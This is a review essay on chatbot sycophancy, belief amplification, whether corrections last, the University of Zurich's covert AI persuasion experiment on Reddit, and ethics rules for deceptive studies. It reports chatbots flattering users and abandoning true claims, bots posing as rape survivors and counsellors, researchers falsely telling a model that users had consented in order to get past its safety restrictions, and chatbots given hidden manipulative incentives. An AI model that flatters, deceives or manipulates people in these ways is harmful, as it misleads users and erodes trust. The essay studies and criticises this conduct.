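A user who objects by naming another answer, such as "that's wrong, it's Sydney", gives the model something to agree with. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that this made small open models adopt the user's position 14 to 50 percentage points more often than saying only "that's wrong". Tests in which the user names an answer therefore can't be compared directly with tests in which the user doesn't.

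*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases. In most of those cases, the chatbot changed a wrong answer to a right one, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give in to falsehoods. It also comes from models released in 2024.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of objecting from the effect of supplying an answer more fully, mostly with small open models. A bare "I think that's wrong" led models to abandon right answers but almost never to correct wrong ones. In one test, Tran took 81 wrong answers that a model had repeated when asked again. More rounds of asking corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But the models also tended to adopt a plausible wrong answer when the user supplied one.

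If the user named the answer, the model may only be repeating it. She might then think two sources support her view when only one does. It is safer for her to ask "What is the capital, and how do you know?" in a new conversation, without revealing what she believes.

### Beliefs after a withdrawal the user prompted

No published experiment appears to have measured what people believe after a chatbot withdraws a claim because they objected to it. Researchers have instead counted how often models give way, usually to scripted or simulated users. Jones and colleagues' models gave way in a few conversations, but those conversations can't isolate the effect of a withdrawal.

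The missing evidence matters most when the user is wrong. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30% chance that two of her medicines are dangerous together. An assistant she considers right 80% of the time warns her that the combination is dangerous, which should raise her belief to about 63%. She objects without giving a reason, and the assistant apologises and withdraws the warning. If it withdraws 50% of true claims and 60% of false ones after such objections, her belief should fall only to about 59%. If she treats the apology as an ordinary retraction, her belief will return to 30%. It may fall further if she takes the apology as confirmation that the medicines are safe.

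Studies of the continued influence effect usually treat belief that remains after a retraction as the error, but here the patient's error would be to abandon a true warning too easily. People might discount a withdrawal they had to argue for, or find it especially convincing because it agrees with them. The existing experiments with corrections can't show which happens, because their corrections didn't depend on whether the participant objected.

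### Mutual belief amplification

In a long conversation, a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, and those replies can strengthen the beliefs. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. In their account, a chatbot adapts to a worried or grandiose user by validating the user's belief. The user takes the validation as outside support and states the belief more strongly, which then shapes the chatbot's next reply.

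Their data come entirely from simulations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia who had not been invited to a team lunch. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (β = 0.37), and the reverse was also true (β = 0.45).

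The simulations show that a chatbot's replies can become more paranoid in response to what a user writes, although the researchers had told some of the chatbots to be reinforcing. No people took part, so the simulations can't show that a person would become more paranoid in turn. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that nobody knows how common such amplification is. They also report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but those cases can't show which came first.

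The Brooks transcript fits this account, and a small test by The New York Times suggests that the conversation's history mattered more than the choice of chatbot. Its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation the reporters started, both models affirmed the supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks himself consulted Gemini, he described the whole theory in his first message, so the model had no earlier praise to continue. A new chat with ChatGPT might still have been influenced by the earlier praise, because by default ChatGPT could draw on his previous conversations.

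## Whether corrected beliefs stay corrected

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people rated a claim within minutes of its correction. A correction that wears off within weeks is of little use to someone who will vote or choose a treatment next month.

A few teams have tested people again after a week or more. The false beliefs in their studies were ones people already held or came from news items, and none came from a chatbot.

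### A month of checking news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who check news with a chatbot get better at judging news without it. Participants had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four news items alone, each a headline with a picture. Two of the four were AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

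The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. It tried to change participants' minds when they were wrong and supported them when they were right. The team had dropped six of the original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them in testing, so participants got more reliable advice than ordinary users would. Participants changed a wrong first answer in 81% of conversations and kept a right one in 99%.

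Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy across real and fake items combined was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, or roughly 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because by then they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from −15.3 to 1.7). So people showed no sign of learning to detect fakes, but they may not have lost any lasting ability either. Accuracy clearly declined only on judgments made right after using the chatbot.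 Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot within the session or were tired. Tiredness alone wouldn't explain why people did worse in the third session than in the first, unless they put less effort into the end of the session once they knew the routine.

The study can't show what caused the decline, because no group did the same task for a month without a chatbot. People might have grown bored with the task anyway. If the fakes in the last session were more convincing, that would also have lowered accuracy on fakes but not on real items. The sample was also small. Of 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the team excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. The researchers acknowledge that they needed a group without AI, but they still conclude that such chatbots "undermine long-term independent judgment", which is more than their design can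 show.

Participants' impressions of what they had learned were unreliable. The group as a whole did not improve over the month, yet 18 of the 67 started out sceptical of the chatbot and became more confident in it. One of them said at first that it hadn't taught him anything, but four weeks later he said it had taught him to cross-check sources.

The study also doesn't show whether people still believed the corrections later. In the second and third sessions, participants judged two items from the session before. Their answers could have shown this, but the team left them out of its analysis.

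### A larger experiment with a control group

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that the month-long study lacked. The researchers showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 parade for Donald Trump in Ohio's Amish country, but its caption said that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

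The team randomly assigned people to get no correction, a set of links, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the caption and the source, and gave its verdict only at the end. Rani and colleagues had recommended this kind of questioning because it might teach people to check claims themselves. In Rani's study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on their own afterwards, but this was one of many correlations the researchers examined and was barely significant (p = 0.047).

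Right after the conversation, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.097). A week later, without help, the chatbot group no longer had an advantage. Its performance had declined relative to the control group's, and in India this was true even for claims the chatbot had never discussed. Performance declined less in the groups that got links or a written explanation.

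Jaidka and colleagues take this as a sign that engaging conversations produce shallow learning. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The chatbot group had gained the most, so it would lose the most if all the groups ended up at the same level. This doesn't explain the decline on undiscussed claims as well, unless the chatbot had first improved people's judgments of those claims too. In any case, people had little learning to lose, because the initial gain was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

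Both experiments mainly tested how well people judge claims without help. A correction can change what someone believes about the claim it addresses without teaching them that skill.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best evidence that a chatbot's correction can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The study included 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against that evidence for three rounds or talked about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

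On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who heard the arguments than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. Belief among those who heard the arguments fell by 21% and 19% of its starting level, which is why news reports often say that the chatbot cut belief by 20%. That figure is the average drop in belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the first study, 27% of those who heard the arguments ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

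Costello and colleagues questioned people from the first study again ten days and two months later. After two months, average belief differed from its level right after the conversation by only 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way. The 14% of people who didn't complete the follow-up might have been the ones who had gone back to the theory. When the researchers assumed that all of them had, the effect was still 12.7 points.

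### The notice in Science

By mid-June 2026, Science, which published the study, had attached an expression of concern to it. Journals use these notices, which are not retractions, to warn readers about a possible problem while they look into it.

According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, people had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers from the public dataset. The researchers investigated and found that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added rows that did not belong in the dataset. Screening matters because the researchers analysed only people who already believed a theory, so a different rule for who counts as a believer changes whose ratings go into the average.

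The researchers reported the problems to Science themselves. They sent the journal a corrected analysis that starts from the raw data, and they say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). As of early December 2026, Science does not appear to have announced a decision, so the figures above still come from the original analysis.

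Other experiments also support the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, and *Just the Facts*, by the original researchers, found similar falls in belief. The two-month result has less support, because it comes from the first of the two studies and it isn't clear whether the Dartmouth experiments included a follow-up.

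*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes follow-ups in which researchers asked about different conspiracy theories from the ones the chatbot had debunked. In one experiment, the chatbot argued against theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. When a second gunman was caught two months later, 270 of the participants answered questions about the new incident. Those whose earlier theory the chatbot had debunked had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people.

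The follow-up to the experiment on Charlie Kirk's killing was larger, with 872 people, and less encouraging. Debunking made no significant difference to beliefs about a church shooting that happened soon afterwards. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points (p = 0.044), but that difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. In a separate, correlational analysis, they estimated that 12% of a person's initial change in belief carried over to the church shooting and 19% to the other theories. These percentages measure how far scepticism spread to new subjects, and people's doubts about the original theory may have lasted much better.

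### Why corrections fade

Short corrections wear off more than the two-month result suggests. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed people 48 headlines, half of them false, and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 1 to 4. One false headline said that Virginia, rather than California, received more federal money than any other state. Participants then saw corrections of 18 of the false headlines, mixed in with confirmations of true ones. They rated all the headlines again right away and once more after a week (351 people in the first experiment) or a month (369 in the second). Both times, they also said how sure they were that a correction had appeared.

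The corrections immediately lowered belief in the false headlines by about half a standard deviation or more. Belief then rose again, but after a month people still believed the corrected headlines less than the uncorrected false ones.

The researchers attribute this rise to memory. A person who sees the Virginia headline again a month later may recognise it but forget the correction. Because people tend to take familiar statements as true, she is then more likely to believe the headline.

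The data fit this account. When people were certain, both at first and a month later, that they had seen a correction, their belief stayed at least one standard deviation below its starting level. When they were certain at first but not a month later, their belief fell by a similar amount, then rose until it no longer differed significantly from its starting level. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had found a similar link by comparing people with better and worse memories for corrections. Wahlheim's team found it by comparing headlines rated by the same person, so it can't just reflect differences between attentive and inattentive people.

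But memory and belief could also be linked because belief affects what people say they remember. Participants rated a headline's accuracy and their memory of its correction on the same screen. Someone who had decided that a headline was false could have inferred that it had been corrected.

Familiarity alone seems to have had only a small effect. Uncorrected false headlines became slightly more believable with repetition, by about 0.08 standard deviations between the last two ratings. The effect of confirming true headlines also faded, by at least 0.38 standard deviations. This suggests that most of the change came from people forgetting what the correction or confirmation had said.

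### The formats that lasted

Wahlheim and colleagues compared three correction formats. The first repeated the false detail and labelled it false, the second gave only the true detail, and the third showed the labelled false detail followed by the true one. The table gives the difference in belief between formats in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Right after | After a week | After a month |
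|---|---|---|---|
| False and true details, compared with false only | No significant difference | 0.21 lower | At least 0.21 lower |
| False and true details, compared with true only | At least 0.40 lower | About 0.39 lower | At least 0.21 lower |
| False detail only, compared with true only | At least 0.40 lower | 0.18 lower | No significant difference |

Corrections that gave both the false detail and the true one held up best, and people remembered them best. The odds of being certain that a correction had appeared were at least 2.1 times as high when it gave both details as when it gave only the true one. Those odds were lowest when it gave only the false one.

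Corrections that repeated only the false detail worked well at first, but their effect faded the most over a month. People learned from them that Virginia was the wrong answer but weren't given California to remember instead. This fits Johnson and Seifert's finding that providing a replacement cause reduces the continued influence of a falsehood.

Corrections that gave only the true detail were the least effective right away, even though people remembered them better than corrections that repeated only the false detail. The researchers suggest that people sometimes mistook a labelled true statement for confirmation of what they had read. Remembering that a message appeared doesn't help much if the person has forgotten whether it confirmed or contradicted the earlier information.

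Showing both details may have worked better partly because people saw that format for 16 seconds and the other two for eight. The researchers argue that longer exposure can't explain the whole advantage, since in earlier experiments people recalled the true detail better when a reminder of the false one came first. Only an experiment with equal viewing times could show how much the format itself contributed.

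No correction format here made people believe the falsehood more on average, even after a month, although some psychologists have worried that repeating a falsehood to correct it has that effect. Among people who didn't remember a correction, belief sometimes ended up above its starting level, but this also happened with corrections that never repeated the falsehood.

The effects of the headline corrections faded and those of the conspiracy dialogues apparently lasted, perhaps because the tasks were so different. Someone who argues with a chatbot for eight minutes about a theory they chose gets reasons they can reconstruct later, while someone who reads 18 labels on unfamiliar headlines has to remember each fact. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of correction over time in one experiment.

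### Beliefs that a chatbot created

No published experiment appears to have tested whether corrections last when a conversational agent created the false belief. Chan and colleagues questioned people a week after the robbery interviews but had not corrected any false beliefs. Costello and colleagues corrected the beliefs their chatbot had created but did not ask about them later.

Ethics makes some versions of this test difficult. In the experiment with Drew in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, all participants got another thorough correction at the end, along with educational material on nutrition and a chance to ask questions. A rating a month later would have reflected that final correction as well as the one from Drew, Dr. Kerry or the web page. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to let some people leave with only the correction they were testing, which might not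 have worked. A follow-up to the conspiracy experiments would be easier to justify, because everyone the chatbot misled had already received the full correction and the team would only need to contact them again.

The other studies can't fully replace this test. When the effect of correcting a headline faded, people's belief drifted back towards what it had been when they first read the headline. Someone misled by a chatbot might drift back towards either her belief before the conversation or her stronger belief after it. If people forget the correction but remember the chatbot's arguments, they could end up believing the false claim more than they did before the conversation, and the correction will have only postponed the harm.

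Whether a corrected belief stays corrected depends on which fades faster, the effect of the false argument or that of the correction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of a chatbot's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. The table applies that figure to the first experiment in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories. In that experiment, average belief started at 55, rose by 13.6 points after the false argument and fell by 19.2 after the correction. The table shows results under three different assumptions about the correction and adds the two effects together, which is a simplification.

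| Share of the correction's effect that remains | Belief after a month |
|---|---|
| All of it, as in the 2024 conspiracy study | 41 |
| 40%, the same as for the false argument | 53 |
| None of it | 60 |

The first row may be the best guess, since the correction was a detailed conversation much like the ones in the 2024 study. People would probably also remember that an AI had lied to them more easily than one label among 18. But no chatbot had misled the people in the 2024 study first, and people who have been misled may still believe some of the chatbot's arguments after the correction.

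The table also doesn't account for anything that happens during the month. Outside an experiment, a person may see the theory again on social media, or ask the same chatbot about it and get the same wrong answer. A follow-up that asked people what they believed, whether they remembered the correction, and whether they had come across the theory again would help distinguish these possibilities.

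## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the experiments described so far, people knew they were taking part in research, so the researchers could tell them afterwards what had been false. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich experimented on people without their knowledge. The team used accounts that posed as people to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users.

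Users of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

### Invented people

The researchers, who have never revealed their names, described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software picked new posts that a language model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models that wrote the replies were given only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the community-aligned treatment, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The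 models drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model selected one to publish.

The researchers falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Alpert and Adams of the University of Melbourne argue in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025) that the researchers did this to get around the models' safety restrictions.

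Many of the accounts used invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful, so they must have considered these comments acceptable.

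The forum's moderators later released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. They checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. The bots mostly argued about opinions, which have no right answer, so their clearest falsehoods were the identities and experiences they claimed.

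### The reported success rates

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Treatment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded from these figures that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and they ranked the personalised replies above those of 99% of regular users. Nobody outside the team can check these results, because the researchers never published a full paper and the archive doesn't show which treatment or model produced each comment.

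According to the abstract, the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out every post that was later deleted. People who found no reply convincing may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would have removed failures from the sample and inflated the success rates. If none of the comments on deleted posts had earned a delta, and deletions were equally common in all three treatments, the success rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%.

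The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also gives a lower rate. It reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is about half the average of the three published rates. Deleted posts or hidden comments might explain the difference. The researchers told users that Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of their 34 initial accounts within two weeks, meaning that it hid those accounts' posts from everyone else. It isn't clear how the analysis treated comments from those accounts.

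The comparison with people is weak even without these problems. The team didn't randomly assign human writers to posts, and it compared ordinary direct replies, including hasty ones, with AI comments that were each the best of 16 drafts. The scoring did favour the humans in one way, because a human comment counted as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion below it. A delta may not reflect a lasting change of belief, because it is a public gesture on a forum that rewards open-mindedness. No one asked the posters a week later what they believed, and some of them may have been bots.

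The researchers profiled people from their posting histories to personalise one of the treatments, but this produced no detectable gain. The personalised and generic treatments differed by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The researchers also reported that no user had raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and took this as a sign that such bots could blend into online communities. But Reddit's systems had caught most of the accounts, and the forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage users from accusing each other of being bots. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that the rule didn't prevent users from discussing the fake accounts.

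### From the ethics review to the withdrawal

The University of Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules. In their abstract, they wrote only that the committee had approved the study.

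The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise and to advise against publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It added that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

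On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

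It is still unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

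### What has changed since

The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin. As of June 2026, the University of Zurich's *Ethics and Integrity* page, an overview of its research rules, included no specific rule for online experiments, though more detailed guidelines may contain one. As of early December 2026, the outcomes of the university's investigation and Reddit's legal demands do not appear to be public.

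Reddit said it had improved its tools for detecting fake accounts. It now asks accounts to prove that a person runs them only if it already suspects they are automated, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). This check would probably have missed the 13 Zurich accounts that Reddit had not blocked.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) called on ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant and on regulators to require transparency about experiments on the public. The coalition suspects that companies run many similar experiments with less oversight than academics have.

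People have kept repeating the results since they were withdrawn. Four months later, Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reported that the AI had been three to six times more successful than humans, without mentioning the deleted posts.

### Whether the experiment had to be secret

The researchers' case rests on a real gap in the evidence, because people who know that a study may try to persuade them can be on their guard, while the targets of a covert influence campaign get no warning. Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes the researchers as saying that experiments with consent "can’t simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". They had chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views, and they posted only 10 to 15 of its roughly 7,000 daily comments.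 People who run such campaigns for profit or politics won't publish their success rates, so on this view someone else has to measure the danger.

Critics answer that users of r/changemyview, whose rules banned undisclosed bots, had agreed to hear counterarguments from people but not to be profiled or to hear made-up testimony about rape. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The false identities could do harm even if they persuaded nobody. A survivor might have confided in an account that claimed to share her experience, and the accounts misrepresented the groups they impersonated. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that the bot posing as a trauma therapist would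 probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk research, although she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

The critics are less convincing when they say existing methods could have answered the same question. They often cite OpenAI, which used archived posts from r/changemyview and asked recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. That avoids deceiving anyone, but it shows which arguments testers find persuasive, not whether people who hold an opinion give it up. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants consented but didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This comes closer, though they still knew they were in a study.

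Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer still in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. Participants agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information but didn't know the topic. After four weeks, the chatbot began adding arguments against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the arguments fit naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval extending down to zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

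This result supports the Zurich team's premise, since the usual persuasion experiment would have greatly overstated the effect of the hidden arguments. It also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with consenting participants. It doesn't settle how persuasive invented people are on a public forum, because the chatbot was openly an AI and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mention basic income. The warning may also have made participants more sceptical.

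The Zurich experiment's design could not answer the questions that made secrecy seem necessary. No group saw comments labelled as AI-written, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of hiding this from people. They also didn't vary the invented identities at random, so they couldn't tell whether posing as a survivor persuaded anyone.

The moderators say they would have refused permission, although they help researchers who ask in advance and only want to observe. If the researchers had asked and accepted the refusal, some version of their question would have gone unanswered, at least on that forum.

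### Why the falsehoods could not be corrected

The experiment's only correction was a public announcement. It came almost six weeks after the researchers contacted the moderators and about five months after the earliest comments. A user who had left the forum by then, or who missed the post, may still believe she debated a shelter worker.

The researchers could have sent private messages to many of the people whose posts they had answered, since their software had selected those posts and in some cases profiled the people who wrote them. No account of the case mentions such messages, and they would not have reached people who had only read the threads. The researchers had no way to identify these readers, so nobody could debrief them individually or find out what they had come to believe.

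In the announcement, the moderators also couldn't tell readers which of their beliefs needed correcting because, unlike the correcting chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments, they had no record of what each person had read. They could only list the 13 accounts that were still active and leave those accounts' comments up for people to look through. Reddit later removed the comments, which stopped the false stories from misleading new readers but made it harder for earlier readers to recognise what they had seen, unless they knew to look for the archive.

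A reader who does find a comment there has to work out how much of it to discard. An argument that unequal pay would divide teachers is as strong as it was when she thought a person had written it, but a claim to have seen something first-hand at a shelter is no longer evidence. If both helped change her mind, she may not remember how much each contributed.

The announcement may also have made people doubt things that were true. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Readers who know some of the survivors on r/changemyview were invented, but not which ones, may doubt real survivors too.

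## Consent, deception and debriefing in laboratory studies

Unlike the users of r/changemyview, the people in the laboratory experiments had agreed to take part in research. But most of them didn't know which statements would be false, because knowing would have spoiled the experiment. The case for misleading them depends largely on debriefing, in which researchers tell participants after a study what was false or hidden and why.

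### The rules

American psychologists follow the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002). Under Standard 8.07, they may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive participants about research expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

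The association's wording on false beliefs used to be broader. In 1982 it expected investigators to try to remove any misconceptions that had arisen, according to Athabasca University's *Principle H*. Under the current Standard 8.08, psychologists have to take reasonable steps to correct the misconceptions they are aware of, and they may not be aware of any if they don't measure beliefs after the debriefing.

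The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support. It exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part, provided the interventions are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* quotes the rule's examples, which include playing an online game, and its condition on deception. A study that misleads people about its nature or purposes is exempt only if they were told beforehand that they would be unaware of or misled about these, and then agreed to take part. The rule's preamble, quoted by Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, calls this authorised deception.

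The reasoning behind the exemption appears in SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation from the committee that advises the US government on research ethics. When the risk is low and people have agreed in advance, review by an ethics board is likely to add little protection. But researchers who study false beliefs often can't know that the risk is low, because they may be trying to find out whether a falsehood outlasts its correction.

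Other deceptive studies go to an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires the lead researcher to justify the deception and show that the alternatives are inadequate. A board can approve a study that gives no advance notice of deception if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life. This standard may become easier to meet as chatbots spread, since many people already get false answers from them.

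The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A false claim about spinach would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption probably covers a chatbot built for one experiment, but its makers would still have to follow ordinary research ethics.

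### Hidden incentives as authorised deception

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied whether a chatbot could steer people who asked it for advice. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Some incentives were harmful, such as selling a product or extracting personal data, while others were supposed to benefit the user. In some conditions, the model also had a profile of the participant's personality, values and background, drawn from a questionnaire.

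Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Automated detection of manipulative language barely predicted how far a person's belief would move. This suggests that reading sample conversations is a poor way for an ethics board to judge the risk of such a study.

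Shen and colleagues treated the hidden incentives as authorised deception. In the consent form, they said they would not describe all the details up front, to keep the results valid, and that some content might involve "mild persuasive language". The form didn't mention hidden incentives, or that the chatbot might use participants' questionnaire answers to persuade them. The form probably meets the federal definition, because participants knew that they would be unaware of something. But by agreeing not to hear every detail, they hardly agreed to take advice from a chatbot that was working against them. A review board approved the study, so its legality didn't depend on the exemption.

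At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive, explained the purpose of the study and invited questions. Participants could withdraw their data at any point. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate their beliefs again afterwards, so they can't show that the debriefing undid the chatbot's influence. A person who learns that a chatbot was set up to sell her something still has to work out which parts of its advice were bad.

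### What the other studies disclosed

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. In four of the five groups, a language model had tailored the texts to each reader's profile, which included her political orientation and a value that mattered to her. The team had trained some of the models on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments. Texts from these models moved attitudes about three times as far as neutral texts.

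The paper states that the study needed no ethics review because it only collected questionnaire data "without any intervention on human participants". This is hard to accept because the team randomly assigned people to texts meant to change their attitudes, and US federal rules define intervention to include manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Those rules may not bind a French laboratory, and an American university might well have found the study exempt, since at least one of its topics, whether to keep the penny, was innocuous. But the paper does not report that anyone outside the team checked whether the study needed review.

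| Experiment | What people knew beforehand | Outside review | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories | Information might be inaccurate | Committee ruled it exempt | Written disclosure and a corrective conversation |
| Assistant that was always wrong | Some deception was necessary | Board approved it | Full debriefing promised |
| Drew, the self-correcting chatbot | The study was about using a social chatbot | Board approved it | Correction, educational material and a chance to ask questions |
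| Advice with hidden incentives | The researchers would withhold some details | Board approved it | Disclosure of the incentive and purpose |
| Tailored political texts | Consent obtained twice, wording not published | None | Full debriefing |

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee defend not warning participants about false statements on the grounds that real chatbots make errors without warning. Realism is a reasonable argument, but they could have kept Drew just as realistic while showing the usual notice that chatbots can make mistakes. Participants had no chance to decline to be misled, and their only protection was the correction at the end.

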